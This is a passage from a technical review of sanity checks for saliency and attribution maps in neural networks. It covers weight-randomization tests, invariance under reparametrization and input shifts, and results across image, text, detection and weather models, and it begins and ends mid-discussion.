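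For groups of equal size and a fivefold difference in activation, the bound is about 0.063. The table shows how the bound depends on group sizes. Its last column compares the average contribution per feature, which is the better guide to whether two regions of a map look equally bright. For this comparison, the ratio inside $\gamma$ is inverted.

| Strong activations at least | Equal groups | Weak group 25 times larger, totals | Weak group 25 times larger, averages |
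|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 0.148 | 0.379 | 0.032 |
| 5 times as large | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.013 |
| 10 times as large | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.006 |

Many weak features can thus outweigh a few strong ones in total, even though each weak one contributes little. To see how often this happens, Binder and colleagues measured the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They estimated the probability that the bottom 10 to 50% of activations in each layer would outweigh the top 5 to 15%, and it was mostly low. One reason is that many activations are exactly zero, including at least 30% of them in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. However, the comparison leaves out the activations in between, which make up at least 35% of the total.

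The theorem concerns contributions in the forward pass, so connecting it to attribution maps takes a further step. When two inputs feed only the same unit, many attribution methods give the larger score to the input with the larger positive contribution. Binder and colleagues proved this for gradient times input, a family of LRP rules, and Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features). Their proof does not cover the ordinary gradient, which scores a feature by its weight alone, regardless of how strongly the feature is activated.

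Random weights preserve the size of a strong feature's contribution better than its sign. With equal groups and $K = 5$, the weak group has at most about a 13% chance of contributing more in absolute value than the strong group, but the strong group's contribution is negative in half of all draws. Randomization should therefore leave much of the pattern in a map of absolute scores but may reverse parts of a signed map. Binder and colleagues likewise consider the test most misleading when it uses absolute scores.

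### Is the size of the activations responsible?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, tested this explanation on a trained VGG-16. At each layer they selected either the largest 10% of activations or the smallest 10% of the positive activations, and propagated only these back to the image. They used Guided Backpropagation, the $z^+$-rule and RectGrad, which discards small contributions at each ReLU. In the lower layers, large and small activations produced different maps. The difference disappeared in the higher layers, so these methods produce the same map there even without the strong features.

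Zheng and colleagues propose that each backward step of these methods favours the weights of active units, which pulls the map towards the input image. Randomizing the weights does not stop this. To test the idea, they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead, keeping only 0.25% of the input units in the linear layers. The maps then lost much of their content. A method that is insensitive to random weights can therefore still be sensitive to other changes in the upper layers.

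Their experiment shows that Theorem 2 is not needed to explain why these particular maps survive randomization. For the $z^+$-rule, the rank-1 result already predicts that the starting point of the backward pass hardly matters. Theorem 2 still holds for the forward pass, whatever the attribution method.

### Top-down, bottom-up or all at once

If the problem is that strong features survive in the lower layers, an obvious remedy is to randomize those layers first. Binder and colleagues suggested this bottom-up order but did not test it. Adebayo and colleagues had already included a reversed cascade in their appendix, accompanied only by a caption. Both orders end with the same fully random network, so they differ only in the intermediate stages.

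| Order | What remains partway through | What a change in the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Learned features near the image | The map depends on how the upper layers use those features |
| Bottom-up | Learned weights near the output, which now receive meaningless signals | The map depends on the features learned near the image |
| Complete | No learned weights | The map depends on something the network learned |

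Hedström and colleagues compared the top-down and bottom-up cascades on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in either order, but SSIM fell faster in the bottom-up order. Every method also scored better in that order, and the gaps between methods narrowed. Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule, which had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down order, responded clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, perhaps because scoring by SSIM still favored noisy maps.

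A further experiment examined the maps of intermediate layers, using LRP with the ε-rule. Randomizing the first layer changed the scores for both an intermediate layer and the output. Randomizing the last layer changed only the scores for the output, and changed them less than randomizing the first layer did. It could not have changed the intermediate layer's scores, because later layers do not affect what an earlier layer computes. The smaller change at the output is more informative, and it fits the claim that top-down randomization leaves part of an explanation in place.

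Hedström and colleagues conclude that bottom-up randomization disrupts the model more effectively, though they call for more experiments. They see complete randomization as a simpler alternative that avoids the side effects of partly random networks.

Guided Backpropagation's better scores under bottom-up randomization do not show that it depends on the upper layers' weights, because this order is an easier test for it. Randomizing the first layer changes which ReLUs are active throughout the network, and the method uses those activation patterns directly. Its map would change even if it ignored every weight in the upper layers, and the later stages of the cascade could not reveal this.

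Randomizing a single layer can also have quite a different effect from randomizing layers in a cascade. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains why a network places two images close together or far apart. Over four layers, the rank correlation with the original map never exceeded 0.30 in either cascade, but randomizing the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The cascades alone would not have shown that the map barely depended on that layer's weights.

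### When the last layer changes and the map does not

The argument for partial similarity is convincing, but a map should still change when the last layer is replaced. That layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, so new weights should at least change the balance between those features. Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps on VGG-16 stayed identical after this replacement.

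In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a cat, a dog and a lawn, and the network has one strong feature for each animal and none for the lawn. Both features have an activation of 10. The "cat" output's trained weights on the cat and dog features are 1 and −0.8, and its random weights are −0.3 and 0.9.

| | Cat | Dog | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with trained weights | 10 | −8 | 0 |
| Scores with random weights | −3 | 9 | 0 |

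After randomization, the lawn's attribution stays at zero and both animals still stand out, as Binder and colleagues would expect. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps is 0.5. But the dog now has a larger absolute attribution than the cat, and both signs have reversed. A method that drew the same map before and after randomization would not show the change that produced the new answer.

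None of the three mechanisms prevents such a change. The lower layers fix the scores only of the pixels they ignore, the last layer has no skip connection around it, and random weights still alter the signs and relative sizes of the strong features' contributions. The maps could rightly stay identical only if every feature that mattered came from the same pixels in the same proportions. That is possible for an image of a single object on a plain background, but not for one of a cat and a dog side by side.

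The random-logit test supports the same conclusion. Two classes in an intact network also share their features, but only the converging methods produced nearly identical maps for both.

Binder and colleagues also object that a partly random network is implausible and that testing one seems unrelated to any practical use of a trained model. But engineers often keep a network's lower layers and train a new output layer for another task. A saliency map that cannot change with the output layer cannot show how the original and retrained models differ.

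A saliency map that ignores the last layer can still do well on a test that blurs its highest-scoring regions. Zheng and colleagues point out that high scores mark pixels that activate many units, so removing those pixels disrupts the decision. Such a map can locate the evidence without showing how the network weighted it, which would explain much of the conflict between the blurring and randomization tests.

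Sarpong and Commey expect a map to change "substantially" when the weights become random, and treat this as a necessary condition for an explanation. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its predictions and therefore its explanations, but their results undermine the requirement that the change be substantial. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomization affects a map, but cannot rank attribution methods.

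They suggest two ways to make the score more informative. A tester could compare only the pixels the lower layers respond to, or remove the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both require adapting the test to each architecture, whereas the original test works on any network without modification.

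## Repeating the tests on other tasks, data and architectures

The 2018 results came from a handful of classifiers and from images that mostly show one object. Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have determined the outcome. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so if a random network represents its input well, its map may correctly highlight the digit. The trained network's map highlights the digit too, so the two maps can match even if the attribution method is sound. The same concern applies less strongly to ImageNet, where many photographs show a single object near the centre.

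If this is right, some verdicts should change when researchers repeat the test on other tasks, data or networks. Several do change, though not always for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give.

### What the task contributes

Yona and Greenfeld express their argument as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. $T$ is the task (a distribution of images and their labels), and $X$ is the image. $M$ is the choice between a trained network ($M=1$) and a random one ($M=0$), and $S$ is the resulting map. The image and the network both affect the map ($X \to S$ and $M \to S$). The task determines which images appear ($T \to X$) and what the trained network learns ($T \to M$).

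A second route therefore connects the network to the map, $M \leftarrow T \to X \to S$. In causal inference this is a back-door path, which can make two variables move together even if neither affects the other. The usual remedy is to compute the effect separately for each task and average the results. For an image $x$, this gives

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T=t \mid X=x)\,\big[E(x;\theta_t) - E(x;\tilde\theta)\big]$$

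where $\theta_t$ are the weights after training on task $t$ and $\tilde\theta$ are random weights. The 2018 test is the special case that considers only natural tasks, such as recognizing digits.

The formula makes sense as an average, but "confounding" is not quite the right word for the problem. The tester chooses which weights to load regardless of the task, and holding the image fixed already blocks the back-door path. The task does change the size of the effect, because it determines what the trained network has learned. On this reading, the 2018 result for MNIST is correct for MNIST, but how far it applies to other tasks is an open question.

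The average also makes the test easier to pass, because a visible change on a single task is normally enough to make the average non-zero. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. The first is ordinary digit recognition. In the second, half of the digits are missing their bottom half, and the network must tell damaged digits from whole ones. A whole digit is twice as likely to come from the first task, so for a whole digit the two tasks have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If randomization leaves the map unchanged for the first task and changes it by $D$ for the second, then $\Lambda = D/3$.

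Yona and Greenfeld built three such tasks and compared Guided Backpropagation with the gradient map.

| Images | What the network had to recognize | Accuracy | Guided Backpropagation map after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them cut in half | Whether the digit is whole | Perfect | Clearly different from the random network's map |
| Digits with an added rectangle, an added circle or nothing | The shape (one network) or the digit (another) | 0.99 for each | Highlights the shape or the digit, according to the task |
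| Two small ImageNet pictures joined together | The class of the picture from the first of two groups | About 0.77 | Highlights only the relevant picture |

For the third task, they divided ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. Each image combined one picture from each group, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions, and the label always came from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The fine-tuned model's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for the pretrained one without fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. Gradient maps showed the same pattern. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but in these tasks it is clear which region a correct map should highlight.

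The experiments show that Guided Backpropagation depends on some of the learned weights, but not which ones, because training changed the whole network. Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the early layers of a trained and an untrained network would differ. When the baboon is irrelevant to the task, the network can stop responding to it in the early layers, and the baboon then disappears from the map whatever the later layers do. Nie and colleagues had already found that Guided Backpropagation maps depend on the early layers.

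A more precise experiment would freeze the lower layers, train only a new output layer to identify the baboon instead of the espresso, and check whether the highlight moves. The highlight probably would not move, since Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps on VGG-16 stayed identical when they replaced the last layer. The single centred object can't be the whole explanation either, because Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly the same Guided Backpropagation map for "cat" and "dog" from a photograph of both animals.

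*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) argues from the constructed tasks that a failed weight test shows that the network's structure is enough to produce convincing maps for some combinations of method and task. It does not prove that the method is generally insensitive to the weights. This interpretation is fair when the whole network is random, but too lenient when only the last layer is, because the earlier layers still compute the trained features and only the use of those features has changed.

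### Guided Backpropagation in networks without ReLUs

Results from object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a scene and name it, appear to reverse the 2018 verdict. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three detectors with 15 photographs of everyday scenes. They explained both the class of an object and the coordinates of its box. They scored the maps from the fully random networks by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map looked like the output of an edge detector and whether its texture had changed, with a maximum score of 7.

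| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions of both methods received the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method, but they also mention that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs. Guided Backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on this detector. The score of 7 is therefore a pass for the gradient, which also passed in 2018. A similar result is likely for other networks with smoother activation functions, including most transformers.

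The other scores are rough. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the Guided Backpropagation maps, which kept SSIM high. Padmanabhan and colleagues say in one place that Faster R-CNN fails the test and in another that every method passes it, apparently because they count any visible change as a pass. Their scoring also adds a bonus point for meeting any one criterion. They also ran the label test using an SSD network trained to find marine debris in sonar images, and every method's maps changed.

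Repeat tests on networks with ReLUs have found the same failure at the upper layers. Newer methods that allow only non-negative weights are likely to share this weakness. *Hidden Monotonicity* rewrites a ReLU network as the difference between two streams with non-negative weights, and its SplitLRP method runs layer-wise relevance propagation on them. By the theorem on non-negative matrices, the resulting maps should depend little on the last layers.

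### Methods that multiply by the input

Conclusions about Integrated Gradients and related methods are much less consistent. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $(x - \bar x)$, using an Inception network for images and a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. They randomized both models from the top layer down, with ten random draws per layer.

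For images, leaving out the factor cut the SSIM between the original and randomized maps by almost half. Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, while the maps with the factor still showed the picture. For text, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, and their median cosine similarity to the original maps was close to 0. Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images.

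One reason lies in how a text map gets its scores. A language model represents each token by a vector with hundreds of entries, and a reader wants a single score per token, so the program adds up the entries:

$$R_t = \sum_d (x_{td} - \bar x_{td})\, g_{td}$$

Here $g_{td}$ is the averaged gradient for entry $d$ of token $t$. With random weights, the terms are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel, but the typical size of the sum is still proportional to the length of the vector $x_t - \bar x_t$. If this length is similar for all tokens, the multiplication leaves little trace of the input. In an image, the distance from the baseline varies from pixel to pixel, so the picture remains visible in the attribution map.

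Another reason is that the main comparison uses different measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also report rank correlation for both, and it fell to about 0 for the image maps as soon as the last layer was random, with or without the factor. On that measure, images and text lead to the same conclusion. The difference between them is visible in the maps but much smaller in the signed scores.

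The rank correlations for text varied more from one random draw to the next, as expected for short sentences. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of $n$ items has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for a seven-token sentence and 0.004 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A sentence that short can easily give a correlation of 0.4 by chance, so a test on text needs many sentences or many random networks.

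The label test fits the same pattern. When a model was trained on shuffled labels, its Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits kept the digit's shape if they included the factor and looked random otherwise. For BERT, the maps changed with or without the factor. BERT only classified sentences in these experiments, so the results may not carry over to models that generate text, which need a separate map for every token they produce.

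Results on climate data agree with those on images. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained two networks, one of them convolutional, to identify the decade from a global map of yearly temperatures. The temperatures came from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080. They scored each attribution method against a random map on several properties, including its response to randomization. In both networks, Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient times input did worse on randomization than the gradient map and SmoothGrad, but better on faithfulness tests.

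This result also bears on an objection from the 2018 reviews, that methods that multiply by the input fail on photographs because they arbitrarily treat black as zero. Bommer and colleagues standardized the temperatures, so zero meant the average for that place over the training data. These methods still did worse than the others, even though that average is a far more natural reference point than black.

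### Comparing random networks with one another

The result reverses again in weather forecasting. *GNN-VIEW* tests Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on a graph neural network, which passes information along links between points on the globe. The network predicts the weather six hours ahead from two earlier states of the atmosphere. Its input is about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields, each holding one variable, such as temperature at a given height, at one time. The test covers two predictions for Hurricane Laura in 2020, 50 randomly chosen predictions and 50 with especially large errors.

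*GNN-VIEW* randomizes all the weights at once, with five seeds, and makes four comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trained network's map with random networks' maps | Dependence on the learned weights |
| Random networks' maps with one another | Similarity that arises without any learning |
| Trained network's map with the input | Copying of the input |
| Random networks' maps with the input | Copying that arises without any learning |

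With gradient times input, as with Integrated Gradients, the random networks' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's map. The spatial pattern of the maps was almost unrelated to the input. But when *GNN-VIEW* ranked the 166 fields by their share of the total score, the ranking partly followed the size of the numbers in each field, so the input still had some effect on the ranking.

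The maps of random networks are far from pure noise here, probably in part because of the architecture. A skip connection copies the earlier value of the predicted field straight to the output, whatever the weights are. Every random network therefore depends on that value, and a correct map should show this. A tester who only compared the maps of trained and random networks would find some similarity and might blame the attribution method.

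A simple model shows how to use the second comparison as a baseline. Suppose every map is the sum of a common pattern, which comes from the input, the architecture or the method, and a remainder unrelated to anything in the other maps. Let the common pattern account for a fraction $a$ of the variance in the random networks' maps and a fraction $b$ in the trained network's map. The two correlations are then

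$$r_{RR} = a, \qquad r_{TR} = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{r_{TR}^2}{r_{RR}}$$

If random maps correlate at 0.6 with one another and at 0.3 with the trained map, then $b = 0.15$. The common pattern makes up 60% of a random map but 15% of the trained one. If both correlations are 0.6, then $b = 0.6$, and the common pattern's share is the same after training. The rest of the trained map may reflect what the network has learned, but it can also be noise, so a low $b$ does not mean that the map is a good explanation.

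It would also help to compare two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights, to see how much the maps of equally good networks differ. Methods that involve chance also need a repeated run on the same network as a baseline. The method in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, for example, hides random parts of an image. If the random masks differ from run to run, even two runs on the intact network would correlate below 1, so the correlation of 0.92 that remained after randomizing only the fourth layer may mean practically no change. That value also comes from a single pair of images.

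*GeoXplain* (2026) fully randomized Aurora, a large model of the atmosphere, with five seeds for three target regions. The maps from Integrated Gradients, RISE and ViT-CX (a method for vision transformers) all became nearly constant. The methods passed, but the test was probably easy. If a random network's output hardly responds to its input, the correct map is flat, and any method that measures the response will produce a flat map. The graph network has a skip connection that prevents this, so its attribution methods face a harder test. *GeoXplain* treats passing as necessary for a trustworthy map, but not as proof of scientific validity.

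### GradCAM and smoothed gradients

GradCAM passed the 2018 test based on how its maps looked, although the SSIM between its maps before and after randomization was among the highest. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, give more reason to doubt that result. They randomized ten randomly chosen layers in each of several image networks and measured how much the maps for photographs of pets changed, using 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. Each result comes from three seeds with 32 images each. Networks without a note in the table were trained from random weights.

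| Network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 (pretrained) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ViT-L/16 (pretrained) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 (pretrained) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In every network, GradCAM changed less than all the other methods, including two that the table omits. This is partly because its maps have few cells, only 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 image in a ResNet. Two unrelated maps with 49 independent values have an average absolute correlation of about $0.8/\sqrt{48} \approx 0.12$, so even a complete change would score only about 0.88. Neighbouring cells usually resemble each other, which lowers this maximum further. The 0.90 for the pretrained ResNet-50 is therefore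 about as high as a GradCAM map can score, while a gradient map can score close to 1.

The two ResNet-50 rows show how much training history matters. Pretraining on ImageNet raised GradCAM's score by 0.31, more than the difference between GradCAM and the gradient map in either network. GradCAM's result on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will score on another.

The comparison between small and large networks is less clear. Ten layers are more than half of a ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of a ResNet-101, yet most methods' maps changed more in the larger network. Cedro and Chlebus take this as a sign that maps of deeper networks depend more on the learned weights. But deeper networks also tend to have noisier gradients, as Balduzzi and colleagues showed for untrained networks, and extra noise would have the same effect on the score.

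Cedro and Chlebus also trained their networks on two sets of chest X-rays, but ran the weight test only on the pet photographs, where the maps located the objects best. They reasoned that a method which fails under good conditions will probably fail under worse ones. But a method that passes under good conditions may still fail under worse ones, so passing on the pet photographs is weak evidence that a method would pass on X-rays. *qZACH-ViT* ran the test on medical images, and the verdicts depended on the similarity measure.

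SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the 2018 label test, but the method did badly in a recent weight test on a crop-disease classifier. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomized the classifier's weights from the top down and computed the average rank correlation between the resulting maps and the originals for 40 images of diseased and healthy apple plants.

| Parts randomized so far | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
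|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the next four | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the next four | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. Averaging is another likely cause. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, so it loses the advantage that noise gives the plain gradient map, as in the Smooth MPRT results of Hedström and colleagues. GradCAM's map, however, changed a good deal as soon as the output layer was randomized, which agrees with the original verdict.

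### Vision transformers

Some of the evidence for transformers is as informal as the early work on saliency maps. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes the attention layers of a small vision transformer from the top down and reports that this destroys the maps, based only on pictures.

A more informative case is a transformer that needs no separate attribution method. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, restricted the flow of information so that the network's final summary of an image is a sum of vectors $v_i$, one for each patch $i$. The class score is then a sum as well:

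$$S_c = b_c + \sum_i w_c \cdot v_i$$

where $w_c$ are the output weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The map shows the terms $w_c \cdot v_i$, so it reports exactly how the network added up its score, although not how it arrived at each vector. The price is accuracy. The larger version gets 75.0% of ImageNet images right, against 81.1% for a comparable standard transformer.

Jeanneret and colleagues randomized this network from the top down. The absolute correlations with the original map fell below 0.5 once the output weights were random, and then levelled off. They treat this as a pass. The network also allows a clean check of the claim by Binder and colleagues that faithful maps should change only in part. Randomizing the output weights leaves the vectors $v_i$ unchanged, and the new score of a patch is $w' \cdot v_i$ for random weights $w'$. The typical size of this score is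 proportional to the length of $v_i$, so patches with long vectors tend to stand out in both maps. Any similarity that this causes comes from the network itself, because no attribution method is involved.

Maps can also stay similar when the calculation behind them changes. *Playing the network backward* treats attribution as a game played from the output back to the input, so it can compare the paths that scores take through a network as well as the final maps. On the transformer ViT-B/16, one of the paper's own methods kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 after full randomization, the highest of the methods tested. On VGG-16, LRP with the ε-rule kept 0.341. Multiplying by the input could account for a value of that size, since Sundararajan and Taly got 0.42 on MNIST by multiplying the images by unrelated random vectors.

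The paths, however, diverged from the first randomized layer onwards, almost as much as those of two unrelated random networks. The paths of two such networks don't diverge completely, because random networks share some short paths that end at inactive units. Across individual images, the divergence of the paths was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of the maps (rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value). Two networks can therefore process an image quite differently and still produce similar maps, even when the method's intermediate scores respond to the weights.

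## Changes that should leave a map as it is

In the weight randomization test, a change in the map is a good sign. But a network's weights can change while its output stays the same for every input, and a map that explains the output should then stay the same. Tests of this requirement change something that does not affect the network's output and check that the map does not change.

### Different weights, the same function

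ReLUs make such changes easy to construct. For any positive number $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by $c$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ therefore has no effect on the output:

$$\frac{1}{c}W^2\,\text{ReLU}(cW^1x + cb^1) + b^2 = W^2\,\text{ReLU}(W^1x+b^1)+b^2$$

With $c = 1000$, almost every parameter in the two layers changes greatly, but the network still computes the same function. A test that required the map to change whenever the weights did would wrongly favor methods whose maps change here.

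Most attribution methods correctly give the same map after rescaling. In the gradient map, the factor $c$ from one layer cancels the factor $1/c$ from the next. The same happens in Guided Backpropagation, whose rule at each ReLU depends only on signs, and in the basic LRP rule, which uses ratios of contributions. The ε-rule can give slightly different scores because its added constant does not scale with $c$.

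Weight randomization is still a fair test because new random weights almost always change the function the model computes. The test depends on that change, and randomizing the weights is only a convenient way to produce it.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical scores for two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Many networks have more weights than they need to represent their function, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function. The explanation should not depend on which of these sets of weights training reached.

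The gradient satisfies the axiom because a derivative depends only on the function. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients. DeepLIFT and LRP do not, as two small networks show:

$$A(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$B(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output 0. Otherwise the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. At the input $(3, 1)$ both output 1, and at the baseline $(0, 0)$ both output 0.

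| Method | Scores in network A | Scores in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In network A, the expression inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 between the baseline and the input, but the output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In network B, the inner ReLU reduces the first contribution to 2. The contributions then sum to 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the rise in the output, so DeepLIFT leaves them unchanged.

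For LRP, the violation depends on the version. Versions that include the bias in the denominator when they divide up relevance give both networks $(3, -1)$, the same as gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the problem arises because the chain rule fails for finite differences. But the rule holds in the form they print, which uses single numbers, because the intermediate difference cancels. It fails only when several inputs feed into a nonlinear unit, as they do in A and B.

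Guided Backpropagation gives $x_2$ a score of 0 in both networks, although raising $x_2$ lowers the output. The score is 0 because the signal that reaches $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ is −1 and the method blocks negative signals. The method also violates the axiom when the inputs are never negative, as with pixel values from 0 to 255. For such inputs, removing the two inner ReLUs from network A leaves every output the same but changes the score of $x_2$ at $(3, 1)$ from 0 to −1.

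### When the inside of the network matters

Implementation invariance suits claims about how the output depends on the input, but not claims about a network's internal workings, which differ between A and B. At the input $(3,1)$, the hidden unit fed by $x_1$ has the value 3 in A and 2 in B. Setting that unit to 1.5 and leaving the other unchanged makes A output 0 and B output 0.5. A method that explains hidden units should therefore give different results for the two networks.

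This partly defends DeepLIFT, whose scores differ because the threshold of 1 is in a different place in each network. But you cannot tell from the input scores alone whether two maps differ because the networks compute different functions or because they compute the same function in different ways, so a claim about mechanism needs evidence from the internal units.

Methods that study only inputs and outputs cannot supply that evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem as underspecification: several incompatible accounts of a network's inner workings can fit the same behaviour equally well. Integrated Gradients is designed to give the same map for A and B, which suits it to claims about a network's behaviour but rules it out for claims about its inner workings.

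### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input and the network together so that the two changes cancel. They added a constant vector $m$ to every image and lowered each first-layer bias by $w \cdot m$:

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before. The change resembles an ordinary preprocessing choice, such as whether to code black as 0 or −1.

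A linear model with weights $(2, 1)$ and bias 0 outputs 5 for the input $(1, 3)$. Shifting every input by $(2, 0)$ and lowering the bias by 4 leaves the output for every example unchanged. This input becomes $(3, 3)$, and its output is still 6 + 3 − 4 = 5. The gradient also stays at $(2, 1)$, but gradient times input changes from $(2, 3)$ to $(6, 3)$, so the first feature goes from less important than the second to more important.

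Implementation invariance does not cover this case, because the original and shifted models are different functions that give different outputs for the same input values. Their outputs match only when each model receives the data in its own coding.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs, coding the pixels from 0 to 1 in one version and from −1 to 0 in the other. Both versions classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical for the two versions, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed. SmoothGrad maps changed only when the method being averaged also produced different maps.

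One reply is that the baseline should shift too. If the baseline moves from $\bar x$ to $\bar x + m$, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so does every gradient along the line between them. In the example, the baseline becomes $(2, 0)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(2, 3)$ again. With the old baseline of $(0, 0)$, it gives $(6, 3)$, which correctly divides up the difference between 5 and the shifted model's output of −4 at zero. This compares the input with a different point, because zero in the new coding corresponds to $(-2, 0)$ in the old one.

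The reply works for Integrated Gradients, but it leaves whoever chooses the baseline responsible for choosing a suitable one. It does not help gradient times input, which has no baseline to move. The test also strengthens the objection from the 2018 reviews that methods which multiply by the input treat zero as special. What zero means depends on how the data are coded, and the network's biases can compensate for a shift in that coding.

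Choosing the baseline by a fixed rule does not always keep the map unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a uniform baseline image set to the lowest pixel value in the shifted data. The maps stayed the same when the shift was uniform, but when they added a checkerboard to every image, the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They then made a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limiting it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline all showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

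Adding the cat image did not change PatternAttribution's maps because the method computes its reference from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not affect. Adding the cat to the baseline would have restored the Integrated Gradients maps, but that requires knowing about the shift. Subtracting the average image from the data before attribution removes any constant shift, even an unknown one. Kindermans and colleagues recommend this normalization but warn that it does not protect against every transformation.

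A change of units gives the opposite result. Suppose the first feature in the example is a length, now recorded in units half as large. The original input $(1, 3)$ becomes $(2, 3)$, and weights of $(1, 1)$ keep the output at 5. Gradient times input stays at $(2, 3)$, while the gradient changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. This hardly matters for photographs, whose pixels all share a scale, but it matters for data that combine temperatures, pressures and wind speeds. Neither method is invariant under every harmless recoding, which supports Sarpong and Commey's advice to report the reference and the other assumptions along with the map.

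The cat example also shows the risk of relying on agreement between methods. Three methods agreed on the cat because all of them multiply by the input or by its distance from a reference. Schuster and Boge (2025, *How can we trust opaque systems?*) argue that several methods can give the same wrong explanation, so their agreement counts as evidence only after each has been shown to be robust on its own.

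Passing the shift test is weak evidence too. Guided Backpropagation passes, although its maps hardly depend on the upper layers. A method that returned a blank map for every network would also pass. An invariance test is informative only for a method that has already shown some sensitivity.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The gradient map does well on both the weight randomization test and the input-shift test, but it has a weakness of its own. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged:

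$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^g \exp S_c}{e^g\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

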